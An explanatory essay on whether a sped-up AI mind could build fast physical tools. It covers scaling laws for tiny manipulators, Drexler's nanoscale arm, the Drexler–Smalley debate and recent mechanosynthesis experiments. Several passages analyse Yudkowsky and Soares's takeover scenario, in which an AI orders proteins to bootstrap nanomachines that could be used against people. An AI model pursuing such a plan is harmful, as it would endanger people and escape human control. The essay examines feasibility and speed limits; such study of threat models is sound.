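If a fast mind finds the real world too slow, its designers could put it in a simulated world that runs as fast as it does. In *The Temporal Singularity*, Spigler (2018) imagines whole civilisations living this way. Programmers would create AIs with human-level general intelligence and run them and their simulated surroundings faster than real time. The AIs would do research, including on better algorithms and computers for running the simulation. These would speed up the simulation, so the next improvements would come sooner.

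Spigler defines the Temporal Singularity as the moment when someone starts the smallest simulation that can set off this process. The AIs don't have to become more intelligent, as long as the simulation keeps getting faster. To people outside, thousands or even millions of years of a civilisation's history could seem to pass in a very short time.

AIs that learn to play Atari games are a modest precedent. They can go through thousands of frames per second on a desktop computer, while people play at 15 to 60. The games are simulations, so they can run as fast as the computer allows.

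Spigler estimates that the smallest simulation would need between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ operations per second. He assumes that a human-level agent needs 10¹⁶ operations per second, a middling figure among published estimates that differ by a factor of a trillion. The lower total is enough for 100 agents at human speed or ten agents at s = 10, and the higher one is enough for 100 agents at s = 1,000. The fastest supercomputers passed 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022. If the lower estimate is right, the hardware has existed since then, but there has been no group of agents able to carry out the research without people.

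These totals leave out the computation needed to simulate the world. Spigler assumes it is negligible, which is reasonable for an Atari game or an office full of documents, but not for nature in full detail. A simulation of moving atoms typically advances in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, so it needs 10¹⁵ steps for each simulated second. A drop of water contains about 5 × 10²¹ atoms. If each atom takes 1,000 operations per step, simulating the drop for one second takes 5 × 10³⁹ operations. A computer that does 10¹⁸ operations a second would need more than ten thousand times the age of the universe to finish. To keep up with agents at s = 1,000, the computer would have to simulate that second in a millisecond.

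When a simpler model will do, engineers usually treat water as a continuous fluid, which takes far less computation. A simulated world could similarly leave out most details that its inhabitants never examine. Spigler accepts that a perfect simulation is out of reach for now and thinks it is probably unnecessary, unless the programmers want to convince the agents that their world is real.

The simpler models contain only what their programmers already know or assume, which limits their use for research. The agents might work out consequences that the programmers had missed, but Hutter notes that discovering new physics would be hard or impossible in a virtual world. The simulation therefore takes the least computing power for subjects such as mathematics, computer science and philosophy, which Spigler says may not need frequent data from outside.

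For everything else, he proposes alternating between simulation and physical testing. The agents would work in the simulation, then people or robots outside would build and test the results and feed the new data back into it. If the agents run at s = 1,000, ten subjective years of thinking between tests takes 3.7 days of clock time. If each test takes 30 days, a full cycle lasts about 34 days. Running the agents another thousand times faster would shorten the cycle by less than four days.

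Spigler also thinks that an accelerated civilisation might avoid colonising the galaxy, because space travel and communication would seem unbearably slow. But he predicts that its power use could grow from the resources of one planet to those of a whole solar system within decades, and that it might soon build huge structures around its star to collect the energy. Its inhabitants could spend their entire lives among digital objects, but anyone still living on one of the planets would see the civilisation expand outward extremely fast.

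## Why would smaller machines keep pace with a fast mind?

A fast mind that wants to act on matter directly could use very small limbs. Bostrom's 2014 book gives the reason: a system's characteristic frequency tends to be inversely proportional to its length. We can derive this rule from ordinary mechanics in two ways.

### Shorter limbs, quicker strokes

When someone pushes one end of a steel rod, the far end does not move at once. The push travels along the rod as a wave of compression, at the speed of sound in steel, which is about 5,000 metres per second. The wave then bounces back and forth between the ends, and the rod vibrates at a frequency of roughly

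f = v / L

where v is the speed of sound in the material and L is the length of the rod. (The exact frequency is half of this if both ends are free and a quarter if one end is fixed.) A rod one metre long vibrates about 5,000 times a second, and a rod one millimetre long about 5 million times. The speed of sound depends on the material's stiffness and density but not on the size of the rod, so halving the length doubles the frequency. A limb bends back and forth more slowly than this, but that frequency also doubles if the limb shrinks to half its size and keeps its shape.

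A limb cannot usefully work faster than it vibrates, because its tip would no longer follow its base. Real limbs are much slower than that, since muscles and motors are too weak to drive them to the limit. Drexler (1992), in *Nanosystems*, a technical book on molecular machinery, sets out scaling laws that cover these weaker limbs as well. The force that a limb can exert depends on its cross-section, so it is proportional to L². Its mass is proportional to L³. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so it is proportional to 1/L. The time t that the limb needs to cover a distance equal to its own length, at acceleration a, is

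t = √(2L/a)

which is proportional to L. An arm a thousand times shorter than another has a millionth of the force but only a billionth of the mass, so it accelerates a thousand times faster. It finishes its stroke in a thousandth of the time, and its tip moves at the same speed as before.

Moving a full-sized arm a thousand times faster would be far harder. Suppose an arm weighs 3 kilograms and makes a one-metre stroke every second. To make a thousand strokes per second, it would have to move at a kilometre per second, about three times the speed of sound in air. Each stroke would take 1.5 million joules, and the motors would need 1.5 gigawatts unless they could recover the energy whenever the arm stopped.

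### How small the limbs would have to be

For a limb to feel like a human arm, it has to complete a stroke in the same subjective time. If tip speed stays the same, its length must therefore shrink by the speedup factor:

limb length = human limb length / s

The table applies this rule to an arm 70 centimetres long.

| Speedup factor (s) | Matching arm length | Comparable in size to |
|---|---|---|
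| 10 | 7 centimetres | a finger |
| 1,000 | 0.7 millimetres | a grain of sand |
| 10,000 | 70 micrometres | the width of a hair |
| 1,000,000 | 0.7 micrometres | a bacterium |
| 7,000,000 | 100 nanometres | a virus |

Hanson uses the same rule in *The Age of Em*. He expects a typical emulation to run about a thousand times faster than a person, and thinks a robot body about two millimetres tall would feel natural to it. He reasons that human reaction times suit the natural rhythm of a human body, so a mind that reacts a thousand times faster needs a body whose rhythm is a thousand times faster too.

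Bostrom's nanoscale manipulators are much smaller than most fast minds would need. At the speedup in his teacup example, s = 10,000, a matching arm would be as long as a hair is wide, which is hundreds of times longer than a nanoscale one. A nanoscale arm would feel natural only to a mind running several million times faster than a brain. A slower mind could still use such arms for work that requires them, such as placing single molecules, but it would have to leave the individual movements to an automatic controller, as people do with engines that turn faster than any hand could.

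Making a body small enough for its limbs to keep pace with a fast mind does not make the rest of the world feel normal, because fall times don't shrink in proportion to body size. An object takes about 0.6 seconds to fall from the head height of a person 1.7 metres tall. It takes 19 milliseconds to fall from the head height of a body 1.7 millimetres tall, which is 19 subjective seconds at s = 1,000. Relative to its body size, the fast mind would experience gravity a thousand times weaker than ours.

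Small objects also stick together. In a talk on miniature machinery, the physicist Richard Feynman warned that "all things do not simply scale down in proportion" and gave the attraction between molecules as an example (Feynman 1960, quoted in Freitas and Merkle 2004, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*). An object's weight shrinks with the cube of its length, while the area where it touches something else shrinks only with the square. A very small hand might therefore have more trouble letting go of an object than lifting it.

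### An arm 100 nanometres long

*Nanosystems* contains a detailed design for a nanoscale arm, which nobody has built. The arm is a cylinder about 100 nanometres long and 30 to 35 wide, made of about four million atoms. Freitas and Merkle count 49 parts, not including the base, and allow ten million atoms for the arm and its supports. Thousands of these arms would fit in a cubic micrometre.

Freitas (1999) explains in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* how the arm would move. Drive shafts from outside turn gears that screw a telescoping section in or out, and two pairs of slanted joints swing the arm around. Fresh tools and materials reach the tip through a central channel seven nanometres wide.

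Drexler's arm would be slower than the matching rule suggests. Its tip moves at about one centimetre per second, so a full sweep of 100 nanometres takes ten microseconds. A human arm moving at one metre per second takes 0.7 seconds to sweep 70 centimetres. The small arm is seven million times shorter but completes its sweep only 70,000 times faster. At s = 1,000,000, a full sweep would last ten subjective seconds. The arm can make about a million movements a second, but only if each covers about ten nanometres.

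A low tip speed limits the heat. Freitas estimates that a moving arm gives off 0.1 trillionths of a watt even when it carries nothing. At that rate, a cubic centimetre packed with working arms would release a kilowatt. The power rises with the square of the tip speed, so if the same arms moved at one metre per second, like the human arm, the cubic centimetre would release ten megawatts.

Shrinking the arms further makes the heat problem worse. According to Freitas, an arm's heat output at a given tip speed is proportional to the square of its length, while its volume is proportional to the cube. Packed arms a tenth as long therefore release ten times as much heat per cubic centimetre. A designer can slow the arms down, space them out or cool them better, but slowing them gives up some of the speed that shrinking was supposed to provide.

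### Jostling, drag and distance

Heat also makes everything shake. The typical displacement of an arm's tip is

√(kT / kₛ)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and kₛ is the arm's stiffness, the force it takes to push the tip a given distance. Drexler's arm has a stiffness of about 25 newtons per metre, so at body temperature its tip shakes by about 0.013 nanometres, less than a tenth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. Stiffness shrinks in proportion to length, so smaller arms shake more. Drexler made the arm thick and stubby for this reason.

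An arm that drifts too far at the wrong moment may attach a molecule in the wrong place. In *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler takes 0.15 nanometres as a typical tolerance. At a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre, bending the arm that far takes over 50 times kT, the scale of thermal energy, so it almost never happens by chance. He considers an error rate of one in 10¹⁵ operations possible. At a million operations a second, each arm would then make about one error every 32 years.

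The chance of a large displacement falls exponentially as stiffness increases. Halving the stiffness would make a displacement of 0.15 nanometres hundreds of billions of times more likely. An arm with the same proportions as Drexler's but ten nanometres long would have a tenth of the stiffness, and its tip would be that far out of place roughly one time in a thousand. Arms that have to place individual atoms at room temperature therefore can't be much smaller than Drexler's, even though smaller arms would be faster according to the scaling law.

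The simple law also ignores drag from liquids. To something this small, water behaves like thick syrup, and an arm stops almost as soon as its motor does. At a given tip speed, the power an arm loses to drag is proportional to its length, so making packed arms ten times shorter produces a hundred times as much heat per cubic centimetre. By a rough estimate, water would slow Drexler's arm about as much as its own bearings and gears do. He avoids this drag by having the arm work in a vacuum.

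The arm still needs power and instructions, and supplying them can make it much slower. *Nanosystems* also describes a much simpler machine that floats in a liquid and gets both from pressure pulses. Freitas and Merkle explain that its pistons respond to different pressures, so a pulse that moves one piston also moves all those that respond to lower pressures. The pistons can take ten million steps a second, but each operation takes about 50,000 steps, so the machine completes only about 200 operations a second. It would take about a day to build something as complex as itself, which is about 2,700 subjective years at s = 1,000,000.

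Sending the pulses more often would help only up to a point. Freitas and Merkle calculate that signals at 100 million pulses a second could heat the surrounding liquid considerably unless they traveled only a very short distance. Friction in the pistons also rises with the square of their speed.

Distance also matters if a mind wants to control each movement itself. A signal at two thirds of the speed of light travels only 200 metres in a microsecond. If an arm finishes an operation in that time, the mind would have to be within 100 metres to learn the result before ordering the next operation, because signals must travel both ways.

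Drexler's arm largely avoids the delay because it follows a fixed program and is so reliable that it hardly needs to sense what it is doing. The arm would finish just as soon if the mind were on another continent or ran at human speed. A fast mind would be more useful for writing the program and deciding what to do when something went wrong.

### From one arm to a gram

A fast arm can handle only a minute amount of matter. Suppose we want one gram of diamond, which contains about 5 × 10²² carbon atoms. Drexler's arm makes a million short movements a second. Freitas and Merkle assume two movements per atom, one to carry it to the workpiece and one to go back for the next. One arm then places 500,000 atoms a second, and the gram takes

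5 × 10²² / 500,000 = 10¹⁷ seconds

or about 3.2 billion years. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, a paper that proposes a way to combine many such devices into one factory, assumes a million atoms a second for a single device and still arrives at more than a billion years. A mind at s = 1,000,000 could direct every movement of a single arm for a year of clock time without making anything visible to the naked eye.

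But the arm itself is very light. If it contains ten million atoms, including its supports, it can place its own mass in 20 seconds, so a gram of arms could place a gram of atoms in the same time, as the table shows. Freitas and Merkle calculate 40 seconds, while Drexler's own estimate is about five.

| Number of arms | Combined mass | Time to place one gram |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ grams | 3.2 billion years |
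| 1 billion | 0.2 micrograms | 3.2 years |
| 1 trillion | 0.2 milligrams | 28 hours |
| 5,000 trillion | 1 gram | 20 seconds |

In the last row, the arms would give off at least 500 watts, and more when carrying loads. At an error rate of one in 10¹⁵, the finished gram would contain about 50 million misplaced atoms. That may be harmless in a block of diamond, but a machine made of molecular parts would need spare parts or some other way to tolerate faults.

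No mind could direct 5,000 trillion arms one by one. A mind at s = 1,000,000 experiences one second for each microsecond of clock time, and in that microsecond the arms together make 5,000 trillion movements. Drexler's solution is to broadcast the same instructions to every machine, which works well if they are all making identical parts. Making different parts would require more instructions, or computers beside the arms to work out the details.

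The arms could build more arms. Freitas and Merkle start with 50,000 of them, weighing about a hundred-billionth of a gram in total, and let the number double every 40 seconds. After 32 doublings, or about 21 minutes, the arms can place 10²⁰ atoms, or two milligrams, a second, so building a gram takes another eight minutes. This assumes that the first 50,000 arms already exist, that they never run out of raw materials and that heat doesn't slow them down. At s = 1,000,000, the 21 minutes would last 40 subjective years.

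Machines without arms could be faster still. In Drexler's molecular mills, tools on moving belts press molecules onto workpieces. Freitas and Merkle estimate that mills could make 40 times as much per second as arms of the same total mass, and that a seed system of mills could reach the same output in 28 seconds instead of 21 minutes. But each mill repeats a single operation, so it makes only one kind of part. For large quantities, a fast mind's quickest option might therefore be a production line with few arms, which would need little attention once it was running.

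### Why large products stay slow

The parts still have to be put together. In Drexler's plan, called convergent assembly, the smallest machines make tiny blocks, larger machines join these into larger blocks, and so on. If each machine joins a thousand pieces, ten levels are enough to get from molecules to a car. But the machines at each level have to be about as large as the things they join, and by the frequency law, larger machines run more slowly.

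Freitas and Merkle describe a version in which each stage joins eight cubes into one twice as wide, and the last stage takes 100 seconds to produce a cube one metre across. If time is proportional to size, the stage before takes 50 seconds, the one before that 25, and so on. Thirty stages lead from one nanometre to one metre, and with enough machines working side by side they take a total of

100 + 50 + 25 + … = just under 200 seconds

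All the stages up to blocks about a millimetre wide take a fifth of a second combined, so making the nanoscale arms a thousand times faster would save almost nothing. The last stage, which joins the final eight pieces, takes half the total time. At s = 1,000,000, the mind would wait three subjective years for it to finish.

Drexler similarly calculates that nanoscale machines could make about a million times as much per second as ordinary machines of the same mass, but that a complete factory would be about as productive as the final assembly stage of an ordinary one. The desktop factory in *Nanosystems* weighs about a kilogram and has ten stages. Freitas and Merkle say it takes about an hour to make a kilogram of products. That would be extraordinary for a machine that starts from simple molecules, but an hour is 114 subjective years for a mind at s = 1,000,000.

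Living things also gain less speed from being small than the frequency law would suggest. Freitas and Merkle compared the reproduction times of 126 species and nine real or proposed machines, and found that the time grows with the fourth root of mass. An organism a thousand times shorter than another has about a billionth of the mass, so by this trend it reproduces about 180 times faster rather than a thousand times. Reproduction involves growing, feeding and moving materials as well as moving limbs, so the trend doesn't contradict the law for a single limb, but it suggests that a whole system may speed up less than its parts.

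A fast mind could avoid the slowest stages of assembly by building only small machines. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* mentions that small products can work together under distributed control instead of being physically attached. A swarm of millimetre-sized robots would need only the first fifth of a second of the assembly sequence, and each robot could move quickly enough to suit a mind at s = 1,000. The swarm would still take as long as any other machine to cross a room, because under the scaling law a smaller limb has less distance to move but its tip moves no faster.

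## Can such small machines be built, and how long would the first ones take?

Nobody has built Drexler's arm, but cells contain many small machines, and laboratories and chip factories make others. The measured speeds of these machines show how well the scaling law holds.

### How fast small machines are today

Kinesin is a protein that walks along fibres inside cells, pulling cargo. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives its top speed as about 200 steps a second, or five milliseconds a step. A mind at s = 1,000 would see kinesin take one step every five subjective seconds. At s = 1,000,000, each step would seem to take 83 minutes.

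That is far slower than the scaling law suggests. A kinesin step covers eight nanometres, about a hundred-millionth of a human step. People take roughly two steps a second, so by the law kinesin should take 200 million steps a second, a million times more than it does. The law describes how quickly a limb can swing, but kinesin spends most of its time on the chemistry between steps. A fuel molecule has to drift into place, and the protein has to split it and release the pieces before it can step again.

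Ribosomes, the machines that make a cell's proteins, also have to wait for molecules to drift in. A bacterial ribosome adds about 20 amino acids a second to a growing chain, so a protein of 300 amino acids takes 15 seconds. That is about four subjective hours at s = 1,000 and almost six months at s = 1,000,000.

Some chemistry is much faster. Carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme in red blood cells, converts up to a million molecules of carbon dioxide a second, which matches the rate Drexler calculated for his arm. But the enzyme performs only one reaction, on small molecules that come and go by themselves, and it doesn't have to carry anything to a chosen place.

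Artificial machines can avoid some of the waiting. Kopperger and colleagues (2018), in *A self-assembled nanoscale robotic arm controlled by electric fields*, made an arm 25 nanometres long out of folded DNA. An electric field moves the arm between positions within milliseconds. Science News' *A robotic arm made of DNA moves at dizzying speed* (2018) reports that this is 100,000 times faster than earlier DNA machinery. The field can drive the arm at up to 25 cycles a second and position it to within 2.5 nanometres, according to a summary in the journal *Science*. The arm can carry small particles but is far too imprecise for molecular construction, because Drexler's tolerance for placing atoms is 0.15 nanometres.

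Scanning probe microscopes are precise enough but slow. They move a very sharp tip across a surface and can use it to push single atoms or molecules. Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues trained software to arrange carbon monoxide molecules on copper, and built a lattice of 37 molecules (*Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, 2025). They collected training data at tip speeds between 0.5 and 5 nanometres a second. Drexler's arm would move its tip at least two million times faster.

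Robots and machines on the scale of micrometres vary widely in speed. In December 2025, engineers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan presented a swimming robot about 0.3 millimetres long, with its own computer and solar cells. It covers up to one body length a second, which is about as fast for its size as a person walking. The mirrors in many digital projectors are much faster. They are about a hundredth of a millimetre wide and tip from one position to the other in about 15 microseconds.

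| Operation | Clock time | At s = 1,000 | At s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbonic anhydrase converts one molecule | 1 microsecond | 1 millisecond | 1 second |
| A projector mirror tips over | 15 microseconds | 15 milliseconds | 15 seconds |
| Kinesin takes a step | 5 milliseconds | 5 seconds | 83 minutes |
| The DNA arm completes a cycle | 40 milliseconds | 40 seconds | 11 hours |
| A ribosome adds an amino acid | 50 milliseconds | 50 seconds | 14 hours |
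| The swimming robot covers its own length | 1 second | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| A microscope tip pushes a molecule 10 nanometres | 2 seconds | 33 minutes | 23 days |
| A fast-growing bacterium divides | 20 minutes | 14 days | 38 years |

The mirror is over a hundred times larger than kinesin but completes its movement about 330 times faster. It is a stiff piece of metal in a gas, and an electric force pulls it directly, so the scaling law describes it much better. A machine's size limits its speed, but how close it gets to that limit depends on what drives it and what it has to wait for.

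### Fingers, water and love

Drexler proposed machines that hold reactive molecules and press them together at chosen places, a process called mechanosynthesis. His best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. In 2001 Smalley asked in *Scientific American* how soon such robots would appear. According to Drexler's notes to an open letter, the article's subtitle gave the answer as "never".

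Smalley wrote that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers", a phrase that the Foresight Institute quotes in its account of the dispute. He argued that real fingers would be too fat for several to fit around a reaction, because they would themselves be made of atoms. He also argued that they would be sticky, because an atom might bond to a finger and not come off.

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the letters the two men then exchanged in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, and the atoms in each molecule would stay attached to their neighbours without being held. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes also build things without fingers.

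Smalley took this as a concession that the machines would need something like an enzyme. He argued that enzymes work in water, so the machines couldn't make anything unstable in water, and that biology has never made a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring the molecules together and prevent most unwanted reactions by controlling where they met. He expected steps "at megahertz frequencies", or millions a second.

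In his last letter, Smalley argued that pushing two molecules together usually doesn't produce the reaction one wants, just as pushing a boy and a girl together doesn't make them fall in love. Many atoms have to move in the right way at once, and an arm controls only a few directions of movement. He expected the list of reactions that would work reliably to be "very, very short".

The argument about fingers doesn't apply to what Drexler proposed. The argument about water is also weak, since industry grows silicon crystals and diamond films without water. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* quotes Drexler as saying in 2004 that some scientists endorsed Smalley's conclusions but none would endorse his claim that water is essential. Smalley's doubt about the list of reactions was much harder to answer, because only testing reactions one by one could show how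 long the list is.

The physicist Richard Jones raised a different problem in his 2004 book *Soft Machines*. He accepted that nanoscale machines are possible, because cells contain them, but he thought engineers should not model them on gears and robot arms. In water at room temperature, molecules constantly knock small parts around, parts bend easily, and surfaces stick together. Cells depend on these effects, which would ruin a tiny gearbox. Kinesin's free foot finds its next foothold partly by jiggling at random, and many protein machines assemble themselves when their sticky parts bump into one another.

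Drexler's design avoids most of these problems by using stiff parts in a vacuum, which violates no law of physics. But the easiest known way to make complicated nanoscale machines is self-assembly in water, which can't directly produce a factory that has to stay dry. If Jones is right that soft machines suit this scale better, a fast mind's tools would work at speeds like those of kinesin and ribosomes, which would seem extremely slow to it at s = 1,000,000.

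In a 2006 report to Congress on the national nanotechnology programme, the US National Academies reviewed whether such machines could be built. The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the reaction rates, error rates, speeds and efficiencies that Drexler's factories might achieve, though it did not call the factories impossible. It recommended funding experiments that would connect the theory to measurable results.

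### Experiments at four degrees above absolute zero

Such experiments have now begun to appear. CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle, has published a series of preprints on moving atoms by mechanical force alone. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes the instrument. In an ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope, researchers rarely know exactly how the last few atoms of the tip are arranged. The company reversed the usual set-up, so that the moving probe ends in a flat silicon crystal and tall molecules standing on the surface below serve as the tips. Each molecule can take an atom from the probe or leave one on it. In 27 of 28 trials, a molecule removed a single chosen hydrogen atom.

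In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the same instrument to add carbon. Each molecule delivered a pair of carbon atoms to a chosen spot. They placed nine pairs in an X and attached new pairs to existing ones to make four-atom chains. They got the intended product in 327 of 351 attempts (93%), and in 84% of attempts at the hardest of the four steps they tested.

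These results count against the strong form of Smalley's argument, since the reactions take place in a vacuum, without enzymes or water. But he was right that pushing molecules together is often not enough. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) pressed the same kind of molecule against bare silicon, and it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it pulled out a silicon atom instead. Cowie and colleagues did much better because they first covered the surface with hydrogen, then uncovered only the places where they wanted carbon.

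Blue and colleagues improved the tool with small changes to its molecule. They replaced one germanium atom with carbon, which strengthened the bond they didn't want to break, and they also shortened the molecule's legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts. They used it to take out about ten atoms in an L shape.

The list of reliable reactions is growing, but it is still short, and none of the structures is a machine. The carbon experiments took place at 4 kelvin, just above absolute zero. Thermal displacement grows with the square root of temperature, so parts shake about a ninth as much at 4 kelvin as at room temperature. Removing silicon also worked at 77 kelvin, where parts shake about half as much as at room temperature. Independent groups will need to check the results. The company hopes to sell this kind of manufacturing and has filed patents, and Blue and colleagues have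 not made their data public.

Cowie and colleagues report how often transfers succeed but not how long they take. They bring the probe closer in small steps and take a new image after each step, and such images commonly take a minute or more. If a transfer takes ten minutes, the microscope works 600 million times more slowly than Drexler's arm would. A mind at s = 1,000 would experience the wait for each pair of atoms as a week, and a mind at s = 1,000,000 would experience it as 19 years.

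### A plan that fell behind

Freitas and Merkle have been working towards this for over two decades. In the early 2000s they started the Nanofactory Collaboration to develop a desktop factory. Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* says it would take in simple fuels such as natural gas and turn out large products with every atom in place. The plan had four steps:

1. Demonstrate mechanosynthesis with diamond.
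2. Use it to assemble complex structures under a program's control.
3. Carry out huge numbers of these operations at once.
4. Build a factory that can make many products, including copies of itself.

They expected to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist writing as Titotal checked on the plan's progress. The title refers to Yudkowsky's phrase for tiny machines made of diamond-like material that an AI might use against people. The project's publications were all theoretical or computational. Titotal found no obvious faults in the ones he looked at, but the group was far behind schedule and had much less money than it wanted.

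The Ottawa experiments have since come close to the first step, although they use silicon surfaces rather than diamond. A pattern of 18 carbon atoms is a modest start on the second step. The third has barely begun, so the plan is at least several years late.

One commenter objected that slow progress by human researchers is little evidence of what a superintelligence could do. Titotal replied that the state of the research and its technical difficulties are relevant to how quickly an AI could invent the technology. They are, but speed would help with only some of the causes of delay. A fast mind would need much less clock time to design the molecules and analyse the images. It could do little to speed up a microscope that takes a minute to produce an image, and someone would still have to pay for the microscope.

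### What living cells prove

Yudkowsky and Soares start from biology. Algae are solar-powered, self-copying factories about a micrometre across, and their ribosomes can make an enormous range of proteins from coded instructions. Some proteins help build materials that are not protein, such as bone and wood. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude in their supplement that proteins could be used to make better tools, and eventually machines that place atoms directly.

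They also argue that living things are far from the best machines physics allows, because evolution is a poor designer. It works by keeping accidental changes that are useful straight away, so it would rarely produce a manipulator arm that is useless until it is complete. It is also slow. They calculate that a mutation that improves reproduction by 3%, which is a lot, takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. (For a population of a million they give 2,763 generations, but their formula gives 921.)

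Proteins are also limited as a material, because the forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. Evolution can easily adjust such a loosely held structure, but an engineer could use stiffer materials from the start.

This is a good argument that nanoscale factories are possible and that cells are not the best ones, but it is less convincing about speed. Stiffer materials vibrate faster because sound travels faster through them, and sound is roughly ten times faster in diamond than in protein. A kinesin made of diamond might therefore swing its legs ten times faster, but kinesin is a million times slower than the scaling law suggests. To close most of that gap, a designer would have to remove the wait for fuel and chemical reactions. Drexler's arm does this by using motors and delivering its materials on a fixed schedule, but nothing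 in a living cell builds complicated objects that way.

Cells show how quickly small machines can multiply. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, so 40 doublings turn one into a gram, which takes 13 hours at 20 minutes each. To a mind at s = 1,000, that would feel like a year and a half. Most algae need 10 to 20 hours to double, and the fastest strain the supplement mentions needs a little over two. Self-copying machines can also run out of materials. The forum post *grey goo is unlikely* points out that a lack of iron often limits algae and bacteria in nature. Drexler's machines would be mostly carbon, which is easier to find, but any rare element in the design would limit how fast they could multiply outside a factory.

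Yudkowsky and Soares caution that something can be physically possible and still be beyond the first AIs smarter than people. Their best guess is that a superintelligence could work out how to build such small machines, because they think the problem mostly requires thinking and don't expect the testing to take very long. Their book's main takeover story does not depend on this guess.

### Making fast tools with slow ones

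Even if Drexler's machines are possible, a fast mind would have to make its first fast manipulators with slow tools. This bootstrapping problem didn't arise in Bostrom's 1998 version of the argument, because the molecular assembler came before the fast minds.

Drexler expected to reach a factory in stages. In the letters that Baum introduces, Drexler suggested beginning with molecular machines that assemble themselves in liquid, perhaps with help from scanning probes. These would give engineers some control over where reactions happen, which they would use to build machines that give more control. In Yudkowsky's best-known scenario, which a commenter quotes under Titotal's post, an AI also works in stages. It orders proteins from existing laboratories and uses them as the first of several generations of tools. In both accounts, the first generation depends on ordinary chemistry and on people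 who work at s = 1.

Suppose that the physical work on the first generation takes T years of clock time, and that each generation of tools lets the mind build the next in a fraction r of the time. If the mind thinks so fast that its own design time hardly counts, the total is

T + rT + r²T + … = T / (1 − r)

If the first generation takes two years and each one is ten times faster than the last, the whole series takes 2.2 years. If each is only twice as fast, the total is four years. A larger s hardly changes either figure, because it shortens only the design time. The formula rests on the optimistic assumption that every generation is quicker to build than the last. A new generation might need a reaction that nobody has tested, and finding one that works could take longer than building the previous tools did.

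The Ottawa results allow a rough estimate of T for building Drexler's arm directly. The arm contains about four million atoms. If one microscope could place them all in pairs, at ten minutes a pair, the job would take 38 years. With 49 microscopes, one for each of the arm's parts, it would take about nine months if the parts were equally large, plus the time needed to assemble them. At the 93% success rate of the carbon experiments, about 140,000 of the two million transfers would fail. Nobody could build the arm this way today, because the known reactions don't produce stiff, diamond-like parts with the right shapes.

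A simpler device would take much less time to build. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that a later, atom-by-atom design for a manipulator of this kind needed only 2,596 atoms. At the same pace, one microscope would place them in nine days. But a smaller arm is less stiff, so at room temperature it might not be accurate enough to place atoms. It might work at 4 kelvin, but then the factory built around it would have to stay that cold too.

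### What could shorten the slow stage

Comparing the two arms shows how much the length of the slow stage depends on design, where a fast mind has its greatest advantage. Such a mind could look for the smallest device that works, a structure that tolerates misplaced atoms, or a route that uses tools people already have.

But design also takes clock time when it depends on large simulations. Titotal points out that accurate simulations of chemistry can take days or weeks even on supercomputers. A week is 19 subjective years at s = 1,000, and thinking faster doesn't shorten the simulation. A commenter on Titotal's post saw a vicious circle, because an AI might need nanotechnology to build computers powerful enough to design nanotechnology. That seems too pessimistic, because a fast mind could find better approximations and many problems wouldn't need the most accurate method.

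Simulations can also be inconclusive. Before the carbon experiments, Blue and colleagues calculated the strengths of the two bonds that might break when the molecule pulls away. The strengths differed by less than 1%, too little to predict reliably which bond would break. For the other tool, the calculated strengths suggested the change that worked in all 163 attempts. A fast mind could save time by choosing reactions whose outcomes are easy to predict.

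A fast mind could also order parts instead of making them. Companies already sell custom-made DNA and proteins, and chip factories make huge numbers of micromechanical devices, such as the projector mirrors. Ordering saves years of work, but delivery still takes time. A one-day delivery lasts almost three subjective years for a mind at s = 1,000, and a batch of chips takes months of physical time. The mind could order many variants at once and so answer many questions with one delivery.

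A mind that isn't extremely fast could also begin with larger arms. Even at s = 10,000, the matching length of 70 micrometres is larger than many parts that chip factories make today. Such a mind could start with custom micromachines after a few months and develop molecular construction later. The micromachines could move and measure small objects at a speed comfortable for the mind, but they couldn't place atoms.

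More microscopes and better automation would speed up placing the atoms. Schofield, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices*, call fabrication time a "fundamental problem" for work with microscope tips and recommend automating it, as automated laboratories do for other kinds of research. If a transfer took one second instead of ten minutes, a single microscope could place Drexler's four million atoms in 23 days. The tools would have to be very dependable. Narasimha and colleagues had to pause their software several times while a person repaired the tip, and retrain the software when they installed a new tip.

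Some delays would remain no matter how much money and thought went into the work. Cells take time to grow, and proteins take time to fold. Bacteria redesigned to make a new tool still need hours to produce a useful amount of it. Each generation of tools is also needed to build the next, so extra laboratories can't work on all the generations at once.

Proving that a tool is reliable also takes many trials. After 163 successes without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 2%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take three million trials without a failure. At ten minutes each, these would take one microscope 57 years, or a hundred microscopes about seven months. An arm working at Drexler's speed could finish them in three seconds, so this delay affects almost only the first generation of tools.

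## Can fast thinking stand in for slow experiments?

A fast mind shortens only the parts of a project that consist of thinking. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar point about computers, where extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. Let p be the fraction of a project's time that doesn't speed up, and suppose that everything else runs s times faster. A project that used to take one year then takes p + (1 − p)/s years, so

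overall speedup = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/s)

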